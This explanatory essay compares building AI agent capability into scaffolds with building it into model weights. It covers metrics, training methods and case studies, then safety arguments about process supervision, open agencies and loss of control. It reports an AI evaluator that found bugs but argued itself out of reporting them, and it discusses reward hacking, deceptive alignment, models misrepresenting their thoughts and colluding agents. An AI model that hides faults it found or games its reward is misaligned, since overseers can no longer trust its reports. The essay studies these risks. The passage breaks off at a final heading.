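# Scaffolding or model weights: where the capabilities of AI systems should reside

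## What a scaffold is and how its contribution is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, determine what it outputs for a given input. Most systems that people now use for programming, research or office work surround the model with ordinary software called a scaffold, which assembles the text the model receives, runs the commands it writes, stores notes between steps and ends the session when the work is over. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two prominent programming agents, are models running inside scaffolds. A developer who wants a better agent can retrain the weights, rewrite the scaffold or do both. The choice affects what an improvement costs, how much of the system's workings people can read, and what remains when someone replaces the model or the scaffold.

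AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, defines scaffolding as code around a language model that augments its capabilities, usually excluding anything that alters the model's internals, such as further training. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) draws the same boundary, counting as scaffold every part of an agent that is fixed code and not model output, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each request. Many sources from 2026 call the scaffold a "harness". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, traces the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026 and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Usage still varies. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2027), which covers work available up to August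 2026, classifies saved memories, written skills and reusable tools as "artifacts" and reserves "harness" for the code that controls the run. Both artifacts and harness count as scaffold when the weights are compared with everything else.

### One formula repair in four settings

*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent must modify a VLOOKUP formula in cells G3 to G58 of a workbook. VLOOKUP searches the first column of a table for a value and returns an entry from the same row. If the existing formulas show an error when the search finds nothing, and the user wants an empty cell instead, the new formula has to wrap the lookup in IFERROR, which substitutes a chosen value for an error. The formula in each of the 56 rows also has to refer to that row's lookup value.

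A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes in text, performs a fixed amount of computation and produces one token, a word or a piece of a word. A single pass can therefore produce only the first token of the repaired formula. When a model answers directly, software repeats the pass until the formula is complete, with no intermediate working. *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs* (2025) tests a similar setting. The whole sheet is usually too large for the prompt, so the prompt contains the faulty formula, the error message, an extract of the data and sometimes a comment from the user. The model returns a corrected formula and an explanation in one call. Someone still has to enter the formula into the 56 cells. If the extract omits the lookup table, the model has to guess its layout.

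With a chain of thought, the model writes out reasoning before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input to later passes, which gives the model more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. It can work out which references must stay fixed and which must change as the formula moves down column G. It still cannot open the workbook or check whether the new formula calculates.

A minimal scaffold adds a bare loop and one general tool, such as a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The model can now list the sheets, print a few cells, write a short program that replaces the formulas, and save the file. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of 321 business spreadsheet tasks, comes close to this design. It gives agents a command line, a read-only viewer and a tool that submits the result,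 with at most 50 turns. Chi and colleagues used an equally sparse setting, with a Python interpreter and a tool that recalculates the workbook in Excel and reads cells back. In one of their runs, the VLOOKUP task failed because the model's program built each formula as a string inside a loop and mishandled the quotation marks that stand for an empty cell. Python could have expressed the edit, but the model had to get every low-level spreadsheet convention right by itself.

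The specialised scaffold of Chi and colleagues takes over some of those conventions. Its prompt instructs the model to inspect small ranges, plan the smallest sufficient edit, make it, and then verify the result and repair it if the check fails. The scaffold also adds six tools for common spreadsheet operations. For one of them, fill_formula, the model supplies the target range and the formula for the top-left cell. The tool adjusts the references for the other rows and recalculates before it overwrites anything. Another tool deletes columns in a single operation, because models that deleted them one at a time in a loop lost count when the remaining columns shifted left. The scaffold allows up to 20 read-only requests per turn but only one edit, so that edits cannot conflict.

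Some scaffolds also carry memory from one session to the next. The agent program in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reserves part of its system prompt for this. In the spreadsheet case, the memory could hold a note that the product codes in the company's lookup table end in stray spaces, so the agent would already know this when it started the next month's repair.

### The parts of a scaffold and the path of a tool call

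*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, names three parts that almost any scaffold needs in some form. A context manager selects what enters the model's prompt and in what form, which matters a great deal when a workbook has dozens of sheets. A control loop schedules steps and retries and determines when to stop. An action interface turns the model's output into operations that a computer can execute. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a system without the loop answers once and stops. That paper adds a verifier, which checks whether the agent accomplished the task instead of relying on the model's claim that it did, as well as guardrails that block unsafe actions, an auditable log, and ordinary code for steps too sensitive to leave to a model.

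A tool call is a written request. At the start, the scaffold adds a list of tools to the prompt, with a description of each and the form its inputs must take. When the model's output contains a request, generation stops. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists three fields in the request: an identifier, the name of the tool, and the input. For the formula repair, the name would be fill_formula and the input would hold the range G3:G58 and the new formula. The scaffold reads these fields, runs the corresponding code, and adds the result to the conversation under the same identifier. Then it runs the model again on the longer text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model itself executes nothing. The network generates a tool call as tokens, like the rest of its output, and other software makes any changes to the workbook.

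Chi and colleagues print a short example session in which the user wants a value copied from one sheet to another if the two sheets agree on a key. The model requests the two key cells and gets back the same street address for both. It then requests the source cell, which holds 15100, and finally sends a small program that writes the number, saves the file and reopens it to check. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that the prompt grows with every exchange, while the model's context window limits how many tokens it can handle in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can exhaust this window. The loop in *Agents' Last Exam* therefore checks after each tool result whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold for compression.

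### Procedure, information, and work done elsewhere

These components supply three things. The first is a procedure, an order of steps that the model could in principle follow unprompted, such as inspecting before editing and verifying afterwards. The second is information that the model lacks and could not have learned in training, such as what a user typed into column G this morning. The third is computation or action carried out elsewhere, as when Excel recalculates the workbook or the file system saves it.

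A single component often supplies more than one of them. The fill_formula tool contains a procedure for copying formulas safely and also does the copying. Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, use a scaffold for legal classification that retrieves similar labelled cases, has the model draft an answer, and then retrieves further cases for and against the draft. The sequence is a procedure and the cases are information. The difference affects where a capability can reside, since Zhao and colleagues trained scaffold procedures into a model's weights but hold that live access to outside tools cannot be trained in. Determining how much of a mixed scaffold a better-trained model would make redundant therefore requires separating the kinds first.

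### Three ways to train the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples of the desired output. It adjusts the weights to make each token of an example more probable given the text before it, by minimising the sum of −log p(a | c), where a is a step in the example and c is everything that precedes it. For a spreadsheet agent, an example might be the record of a successful session, in which the model's reasoning and tool calls are the targets and the tools' replies serve only as context. The main weakness, which Luo and colleagues describe, is that the records contain only situations that a competent demonstrator reached, so an agent that makes an early mistake ends up in a situation that no example covered.

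Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and makes the outputs that earned reward more likely. Chi and colleagues give an attempt a reward of 1 if every cell in the region the task concerns matches a reference workbook, and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each one with a baseline drawn from the group's results, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point. This reward doesn't show which step went wrong. If every attempt in a group fails, they all receive the same reward and can't be ranked, which is partly why the team trained inside the specialised scaffold, where the untrained model already had a usable success rate.

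Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", which can be another model or a larger system. If the teacher provides only finished text, distillation amounts to supervised fine-tuning on that text. If the teacher's probabilities for each next token are also available, the student can learn from those too, including the probabilities of tokens the teacher did not choose. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each position. Training then reduces the difference between the student's and teacher's distributions, so the student is corrected in the situations that its own mistakes produce. The teacher and student can start from the same weights. Zhao and colleagues give a frozen copy of the model the context prepared by a scaffold, and train another copy to match it when given only the question.

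### Uplift and absorbed share

Write S(w, h) for the score of weights w running under scaffold h on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget of time and tokens. The score belongs to the pair. Let h be the minimal scaffold and h* the specialised one. The uplift from the specialised scaffold is the gain when the weights stay the same:

uplift = S(w, h*) − S(w, h)

Keeping w constant is the essential control. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses GPT-4.1 in both arms when it compares two ways of presenting a worksheet to a model on 50 cases. In the experiments of Chi and colleagues, the same four-billion-parameter model solved 12.0% of the tasks in an existing spreadsheet benchmark with the sparse tools, 15.6% with the prescribed way of working added, and 19.3% with the full tool set. The uplift from the sparse tools to the full set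 is 7.3 percentage points.

The size of a scaffold's contribution depends on which scaffold is used as h*, and the contribution can be zero or negative. *SpreadsheetBench 2* reports results for the model GLM-5 under four scaffolds on 50 tasks. The benchmark's own sparse scaffold reached 15.45% accuracy, Claude Code 14.20%, and two other programming agents, Cline and Kilo Code, 8.66% each. The gap between the top two is smaller than one task out of 50, so it is weak evidence of which is better. *MBABench* (2026), which covers spreadsheet work in finance, found by contrast that the same models did much better in commercial agent products than in the researchers' own scaffold.

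Now let w' be the weights after someone has trained the model to do without h*. The absorbed share is the part of the uplift that remains when the specialised scaffold is gone:

absorbed share = [S(w', h) − S(w, h)] / [S(w, h*) − S(w, h)]

Some invented scores, in per cent of tasks solved, show how the quantities behave.

| | No tools | Minimal scaffold (h) | Specialised scaffold (h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
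| Original weights (w) | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Retrained weights (w') | 12 | 55 | 62 |

The uplift is 60 − 40 = 20 points. Retraining raised the score under the minimal scaffold from 40 to 55, so the absorbed share is 15/20, or 75%. The specialised scaffold scores 62 with the new weights, so it now adds 62 − 55 = 7 points instead of 20. Luo and colleagues propose this four-way comparison for any two components and call the difference between the gains, here 7 − 20 = −13, the interaction between the components. A negative value means the two improvements overlap.

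Many published experiments lack one of the four scores. Chi and colleagues later trained their small model with reinforcement learning and reached 23.4%, but with the specialised scaffold still attached, so this score is S(w', h*). Without S(w', h), nobody can tell whether the model learned the scaffold's procedure or learned to use the scaffold better, or calculate the absorbed share.

Luo and colleagues advise publishing the raw scores beside any ratio of this kind, because it is stable only when the gap in the denominator is large. With an uplift of 2 points, a one-point error in S(w', h) would shift the absorbed share by 50 percentage points. The share can also exceed 100%, because training may teach facts or habits that the scaffold never supplied. A fair test therefore includes a second model given the same amount of some other training.

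### Two meanings of "model only"

When researchers compare a scaffolded system with the "model only", they use that phrase, or near equivalents, for two different baselines. One is a model with no tools, which reads a question and writes an answer. The other is a model with no specialised scaffold that keeps a general tool such as a command line. *SpreadsheetBench 2* contrasts commercial spreadsheet assistants with "foundation models", yet those models work through a command line for up to 50 turns. The "raw base model" of Chi and colleagues already has a Python interpreter. Hebbar and colleagues start from a baseline that includes a task-specific prompt, a loop with one tool and a program that extracts the answer. In the mathematics experiments of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, the untrained model simply answers.

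In the invented table, the choice of baseline changes the conclusion about the same two sets of weights. The uplift over the minimal scaffold is 20 points, and retraining absorbed 75% of it. If the baseline is no tools, the uplift is 50 points and retraining absorbed (12 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 4%. The second percentage is low because most of the 50 points came from being able to open the workbook at all.

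A scaffold's measured contribution can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) reports an image generator that averages 60.52 on four benchmarks when it works directly from the user's request, and 79.28 with a basic scaffold that has none of the skills the method later adds. Someone who uses direct generation as the baseline credits the 18.76-point gain to the scaffold, while someone who starts from the basic scaffold counts it as part of the model and measures only what the added skills contribute.

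## The case for putting capabilities in the weights

Some researchers regard most of a scaffold as temporary. They think it makes up for things the current weights do badly, and that a later model will do those things better without help. The argument goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

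Sutton draws his evidence from the history of AI. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Some twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features. In each case, Sutton argues, researchers built what they knew into a system, and it helped at first. Then progress leveled off, the built-in knowledge hindered further improvement, and a method that used far more computation overtook it. He traces this pattern to the falling price of computation. Building in knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system whose computation is fixed, but the available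 computation grows enormously over periods much longer than a typical research project.

### The argument applied to scaffolds

Sutton wrote before language-model agents existed, so others have had to apply his lesson to scaffolds. Developers add a component because the model fails at something. If it loses track of long tasks, they write code that splits the tasks into pieces. Prithvi Rajasekaran, who built programming scaffolds at Anthropic, wrote in March 2026 that every such component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". When training removes the weakness, the assumption becomes false, but the code still runs. It then wastes tokens and time, and it can make the stronger model perform worse than it would alone by forcing it to follow an inferior procedure.

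Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the company's first reasoning models, called scaffolds a crutch and said that "the ideal harness is no harness" in Latent Space's June 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He gave the example of the video game Pokémon, then a popular informal test of models, in which OpenAI's o3 did not get far without a scaffold. Brown opposed building one to raise the score because he preferred to improve the model at everything, including Pokémon. He accepted that product teams should use a scaffold if it helps them today, but warned developers against spending six months on code that might be "washed away by scale".

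Brown still accepts some tools. Asked about chess, he had no objection to a tool the model can call to check whether a move is legal. He objected to letting the model play an illegal move, see the error and take the move back, because a robot that has broken something cannot undo the action. He would therefore keep something close to a minimal scaffold, in which the model decides when to check. He also thought reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further reinforcement learning on a developer's own data, was a better investment than scaffold code, because the developer can reuse the data to train the next model.

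### From prompted to trained reasoning

The main precedent is reasoning. In 2022, researchers found that a few worked examples, or just the instruction "Let's think step by step", led models to produce a chain of thought and solve more problems. The procedure was in the prompt, so it was part of the scaffold. Other methods called the model repeatedly and combined the results. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) gives the example of Minerva, a mathematics model from Google. Its score on a standard set of problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when software chose the most common of many answers, but the gain levelled off before 100 samples. Similarly, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, wrote in an early 2025 essay that prompting a model to reason for longer gave sharply diminishing returns and that attempts to add tree search had only modest success.

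Reinforcement learning changed this. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without examples of reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek used a template to prompt the model to reason and then answer, and based the reward only on whether the answer was correct and the format right. The team skipped the usual supervised stage because it suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer and began to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches that nobody had specified.

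R1-Zero's trained reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, a drawback that a prompted procedure need not have. For the model it released as R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Outside code could still improve results after training, since a vote among several of R1-Zero's answers raised its AIME score further, to 86.7%.

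OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers the most direct comparison between a hand-built procedure and a trained one. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI built a system called o1-ioi by training its o1 model further on programming and adding a hand-built selection pipeline. The pipeline split each problem into its scored subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then had the model write test inputs, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and a set of penalties, and chose up to 50 programs to submit. OpenAI later ran early versions of o3, which had received much more reinforcement learning, without this pipeline.

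| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | Olympiad points from 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi without the selection pipeline | 1807 | 156 (programs chosen at random) |
| o1-ioi with the full pipeline | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 without the pipeline | 2724 | 395.64 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14 without a selection strategy, so it could already write many of the correct programs but had trouble identifying them. During training, o3 learned a way to identify them that nobody had programmed. When a problem's solutions were hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared the outputs of the two.

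On Codeforces, the pipeline raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, and o3 without the pipeline beat o1-ioi without it by 917. The absorbed share is therefore 225%. o3's training added much more than was needed to replace the pipeline, so the comparison cannot isolate what happened to the pipeline's own procedure. OpenAI also published no score for o3 with the old pipeline attached, which would have shown whether the pipeline still helped. o3 still competed with the help of software, which sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. OpenAI had kept the sampling but dropped the parts written specifically for olympiad problems.

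Scaffolding remains in use in competitive programming. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes two models that had extensive supervised and reinforcement training on programming problems but still run inside a loop that refines their solutions at test time.

### Why training can overtake hand-written code

A further argument concerns how each part of the system gets better. R1-Zero's training used GRPO, the algorithm that Chi and colleagues applied to spreadsheets, with 16 answers to each question. It gave answer i an advantage

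A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for the others. If the correct answers more often include a check of the result, checking becomes more likely on the next question, although nobody identified checking as the cause. *DeepSeek-R1* gives 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million graded attempts, and each batch of them adjusted the weights directly.

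When a long programming session fails, no gradient identifies which line of a hand-written scaffold should change, so someone has to work it out. Rajasekaran describes doing this at Anthropic with an "evaluator", a second copy of Claude that tested what the first had built. Early versions found real faults but then gave reasons not to report them. He read the logs for cases where he disagreed with the evaluator's judgement, rewrote its prompt and ran it again. After several rounds it graded in a way he found reasonable, though it still missed bugs. A scaffold revised by hand improves only as fast as its author can read logs and diagnose failures. Software that automatically searches for better scaffolds partly makes up for the missing gradient.

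The advantage of training depends on having a reward that can be computed easily and often. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to work best on tasks such as mathematics, where software can check an answer, and to struggle with work such as video editing, where judging each decision is slow and expensive. Brown disagreed in the Latent Space interview, pointing to OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, as proof that models can succeed at tasks where success is hard to verify. His evidence was that people use and like it, which shows that such training can work but not how efficiently.

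### Components that developers have removed

Anthropic has documented several cases since then. The best known concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish long tasks early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Engineers added context resets, in which the scaffold cleared the window and started a new session from a written handover. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour disappeared when the company ran the same scaffold on Claude Opus 4.5, making the resets "dead weight". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) adds that such leftover components can hold a model back, and advises developers to keep asking "what can I stop doing?"

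Rajasekaran reports more mixed results from a larger simplification. His scaffold for building whole applications had a planner, a generator that worked on one feature at a time in "sprints", and the evaluator. He tested it on Opus 4.5 by asking for a program for making video games. The scaffold cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a game he could play, while the single agent's game did not respond to input. After an attempt to cut the scaffold back radically failed to match the original's performance, he removed one component at a time. When Opus 4.6 arrived, he removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. He kept the evaluator, which was unnecessary for tasks well within the new model's abilities but still caught missing features in harder ones. He also kept the planner, because the generator attempted less without it.

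This is weaker evidence than a benchmark would give, because one engineer judged a handful of applications by using them, and he works for the company that sells the models. His conclusion also differs from Brown's. He wrote that the space of interesting scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves".

*Agent Harness Design* gives benchmark figures, most of them from BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web. Some of the figures are for compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work to free space in the context window. Under the same setup, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the rise to better choices about what to remember, although the newer models are also stronger in other ways. In search, letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter the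 output of its own tools, so that only the relevant part entered its context, raised accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. The ability to delegate work to subagents, which start with fresh context windows, added 2.8% over the best single-agent runs.

Across the three cases, the scaffold still stores the summary, runs the filtering code and starts the subagents. The model now decides what to keep, what to read and when to delegate, which a developer would once have fixed in advance. The 16.3-point gain in the filtering case came from adding a general tool. These figures support moving judgement into the weights, but they give no reason to expect the machinery that carries out the decisions to disappear.

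An assumption can also become outdated in the opposite direction, when a stronger model needs a stricter scaffold. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, code written by Claude ran in the same container as login credentials. Anthropic changed the design so that the code could not reach the credentials at all. It decided against the obvious fix, giving each credential narrow permissions, because that relied on an assumption about what Claude could not do with a limited credential, and Claude was getting more capable.

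### Search as well as learning

Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit as computation grows, and only learning stores its results in weights. By his own account, learning played no large part in the 1997 chess program. Its strength came from a human-written search procedure that ran during play. His lesson therefore counts against hand-coded human knowledge, and it can favor computation outside the weights.

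Sutton's argument applies differently to different parts of a scaffold, which general arguments about "harnesses" lump together. An instruction to inspect small ranges of a spreadsheet and plan the smallest edit is human knowledge about spreadsheet work, the kind Sutton expected to plateau. A loop that samples a thousand programs and tests them contains almost no knowledge of any particular problem and can use more computation. The o1-ioi pipeline contained both kinds of component. Its subtask splitting and tuned penalties fit Sutton's description of built-in knowledge, while the sampling that o3 kept is a simple form of search. Some designers go further and argue that structures people can read may also scale.

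Brown's more recent statements are consistent with this reading. He ends his 2026 slides with Sutton's sentence about search and learning, but he also gives scaffolds an important place in them. He writes that o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while "scaffolds operate over days/weeks". In a June interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he said that GPT-5.5 can work productively for weeks on some benchmarks if it is reasonably well scaffolded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise reported in March 2026 that tests with modest computing budgets understate what models can do on cyber tasks.

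Computation outside the weights doesn't help with every task. Brown notes that anyone can eventually solve a sudoku by trying numbers and checking the constraints, but a model without web access either knows when Abraham Lincoln was born or doesn't. He also points out that a scaffold can easily make a model look better than it is. Running the model five times and submitting the best response raises the score, but the system may be no better than the original model when both have the same budget.

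Brown's main example in the No Priors interview is the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it at low cost. People later got the disproof from GPT-5.5 by asking it to list approaches and then directing it to explore a promising one. Brown inferred that a general-purpose scaffold could have pursued every approach on the list and found the disproof first, for between $1,000 and $100,000. That is a guess, since the people who steered GPT-5.5 already knew that a disproof existed. He added that each new model, which he said arrives every two or three months, probably cuts the cost of such a result by a factor of 10 to 100. A general scaffold can thus obtain, at a high price, some of what the next set of weights will do cheaply. Brown said that OpenAI encourages its researchers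 to work on the next model instead of running the current one through lists of open problems.

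## The case for scaffolds as the more transparent design

A scaffolded system may be worth its extra cost if people can follow what it is doing, even if the next model will do the same work more cheaply. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, made this argument in 2023 while defending the publication of test results on language model agents. Some people worried about AI risk opposed publishing them because it might speed up progress. He replied in part that agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, so faster progress on them would do less harm than people feared.

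### Safety at a fixed level of capability

Christiano thought a weaker model in an elaborate scaffold would be safer than a strong model in a bare loop when the two systems are equally capable, meaning they have the same score S(w, h) in the notation used earlier. He did not claim that adding a scaffold makes a given model safer, which would be harder to defend because the scaffold lets the model do more.

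One of Christiano's reasons was that AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop to pursue a goal the user typed in, takes steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly. The model's predictions of what people would do therefore shape every step. Christiano expected even the models of 2023 to avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable. This design also doesn't require anyone to turn the goal into a number. When training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, a system can learn to raise the measurement without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Christiano wrote that agents now looked able to reach human-level usefulness before any serious form of reward hacking appeared.

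Christiano also expected scaffolds to let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models. This matters for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim it has acquired. He tied this risk to the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end, as a single unit judged by its final results. If people design the interfaces between the parts, less of the system is optimised this way.

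Splitting a task into parts that people understand also makes it easier to tell what the system is doing and gives people more places to intervene. For example, a person or a checking program could stop Chi and colleagues' spreadsheet agent after it makes a plan or before any edit. If a network produced the finished workbook directly, people could inspect only the workbook.

### The overhang argument

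Another of Christiano's arguments would apply even if agents were no safer than other systems. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a good deal for overall performance, a small extra investment could produce a large jump. Christiano called this an "overhang". As the incentives grew, somebody would make that investment, and the jump would come when the underlying models were stronger. Improving agents early would use up the easy gains, so later progress would be slower.

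He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now, through better agents, would give back half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 of a day. If a day later is worth v times as much as a day now, the net value of the trade is

0.5v − 1

which is zero at v = 2. For technical safety work, Christiano thought that a day when AI systems are very powerful is probably worth twice a day now, and often much more, because researchers will be able to study systems closer to the ones that worry them. His guesses therefore put the trade at break-even or somewhat better. With 0.9 of a day returned, it pays once v exceeds about 1.1. If nothing is returned, it never pays.

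Christiano tentatively thought that better agent design was good on balance, but he would have hesitated to accelerate agents deliberately for the sake of safety. He strongly discouraged anyone from taking this on as a project, since capabilities researchers would find and apply the same improvements anyway.

The half-day figure also depends on agents being neglected. Christiano noted that the figure must average zero across all kinds of progress, because accelerating everything by a day makes everything arrive a day sooner. Only areas with little investment beat that average. Agents are no longer an obvious example, since OpenAI and Anthropic now develop scaffolds as products alongside their models. That weakens the case for using up the overhang early, whether or not agents are more transparent.

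### Where an agent's goals come from

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an existential risk researcher, gave a more precise account of what would make an agent readable. A model trained only to continue text has little agency, but he identified three ways a system built from one could come to pursue goals. The model may be imitating a goal-driven person represented in its training text. Developers may have selected for agency by training the system to succeed at tasks where pursuing goals helps. Or they may have built the agency explicitly, with code that gives the model a goal, asks for a plan and turns the parts of the plan into new prompts.

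Cotton-Barratt considered imitation mostly unimportant, because it was unlikely to produce especially competent agents unless somebody tried hard. Selection scared him, because by default people would not understand the goals of an agent produced that way. He found explicit construction promising. Such a system works out and criticises its plans in ordinary language, so people can read what he called its conscious thoughts. Its goal and sub-goals are also text that the scaffold passes between its parts, so people can redirect the agent by editing a sentence. People still cannot read how the network produces each thought, but he hoped that this process would be much less agent-like than the whole system.

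He warned that if the agency at the top of the system comes from training, the model may have an incentive to misrepresent its own thoughts, and the text in the scaffold becomes less trustworthy. He also warned about automated search for better scaffolds. He saw no great problem in testing many designs and keeping those that do well on a wide variety of tasks. He worried more about heavy searching on one fixed task, or a narrow cluster of tasks, because it could produce a scaffold that pursues the task's goal in ways that do not appear in its internal messages.

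Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted developers to train models to give helpful and truthful individual answers, not to train whole systems to get results in the world. Current practice often mixes the two. Chi and colleagues, for example, rewarded their scaffolded spreadsheet model only for the finished workbook. Their model is small and its task harmless, but R1-Zero's reasoning came from the same kind of reward.

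### Supervising the process

A year before Christiano's post, the nonprofit research lab Ought (2022) published a similar case by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems, as they defined them, rely on task decompositions that people understand and on direct supervision of the reasoning steps. Outcome-based systems rely on end-to-end optimisation and supervision of the final results.

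Their example is whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A process-based system would make the question precise, search for papers, keep only randomised trials or meta-analyses with suitable participants and a low risk of bias, and summarise what remained. People can judge each step without learning whether the final answer was right. Stuhlmüller and Byun therefore thought the approach would suit long-range forecasting and policy, where outcomes arrive too late to train on. The system also has no outcome measure to game.

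Stuhlmüller and Byun also saw how such a design could decay. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of the world. But training adjusts all of MuZero's components together to obtain more reward, so this one need not represent anything a person would recognise. Similarly, if someone tunes a scaffold's components jointly to raise one score, the components named planner and checker might no longer plan or check in any ordinary sense. Stuhlmüller and Byun called outcome-based optimisation an "attractor", because end-to-end training can almost always improve a decomposed system on a single metric, and they described the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". A process-based system could include a component that rejects changes that make it less modular, but they admitted that this protection looked much narrower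 than the pull of outcomes.

*Thoughts on process-based supervision* credits the idea largely to Christiano. Since 2025 it has also been called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". An overseer who thinks about the long term judges each step in advance, and the system gets no extra reward for consequences the overseer did not foresee.

### Language agents and open agencies

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), gave the most optimistic estimate. Their example was a set of characters in a simulated town, each run by a program that stored its observations, memories and plans as English sentences. They argued that such an agent avoids problems that come from expressing a goal as a reward. In an earlier experiment, researchers tried to train an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding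 it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought a language agent told in plain English to stack the bricks would know that flipping one is not a good plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then estimated how this might change the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence. They started from estimates by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Assuming such AI arrives, he gave a probability of 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones, 0.65 that some systems then seek power, 0.4 that they permanently disempower humanity, and 0.95 that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is about 10%. If language agents cut the first and third probabilities by a factor of ten and halve the second, the product falls to about 0.05%. More modest reductions give 1.9%. The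 two results differ by a factor of almost 40, and every reduction is an assumption, so the calculation mainly shows what someone already confident in language agents should believe. It also covers only loss of control, a limit Kirk-Giannini later stressed when replying to the objection that AI which reliably does what it is told would also help people who want to cause harm.

Eric Drexler of Oxford University proposed a different structure, called an open agency. Some models generate plans from a goal supplied as a prompt, others criticise and compare the plans, and separate agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, with budgets and schedules. Independent systems monitor the results. The same very capable model could fill all of these roles. Because one component writes the plan and another has to act on it, the plan exists outside any single network, and a badly explained plan is a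 good candidate for rejection.

Drexler was more doubtful than Christiano about agents themselves. He described those based on language models as "opaque, unitary, and perhaps not the best point of departure" for safe AI. A single model in a loop still plans, chooses and acts by itself, even if the loop records every command. A commenter on *The open agency model* objected that people can also give a unitary agent time and budget limits, and that the members of an agency might collude. The point about limits seems right, but they do not provide the independent review of plans that Drexler wanted. The harder problem is whether that review stays independent when copies of one model fill every role.

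### The objection from end-to-end training

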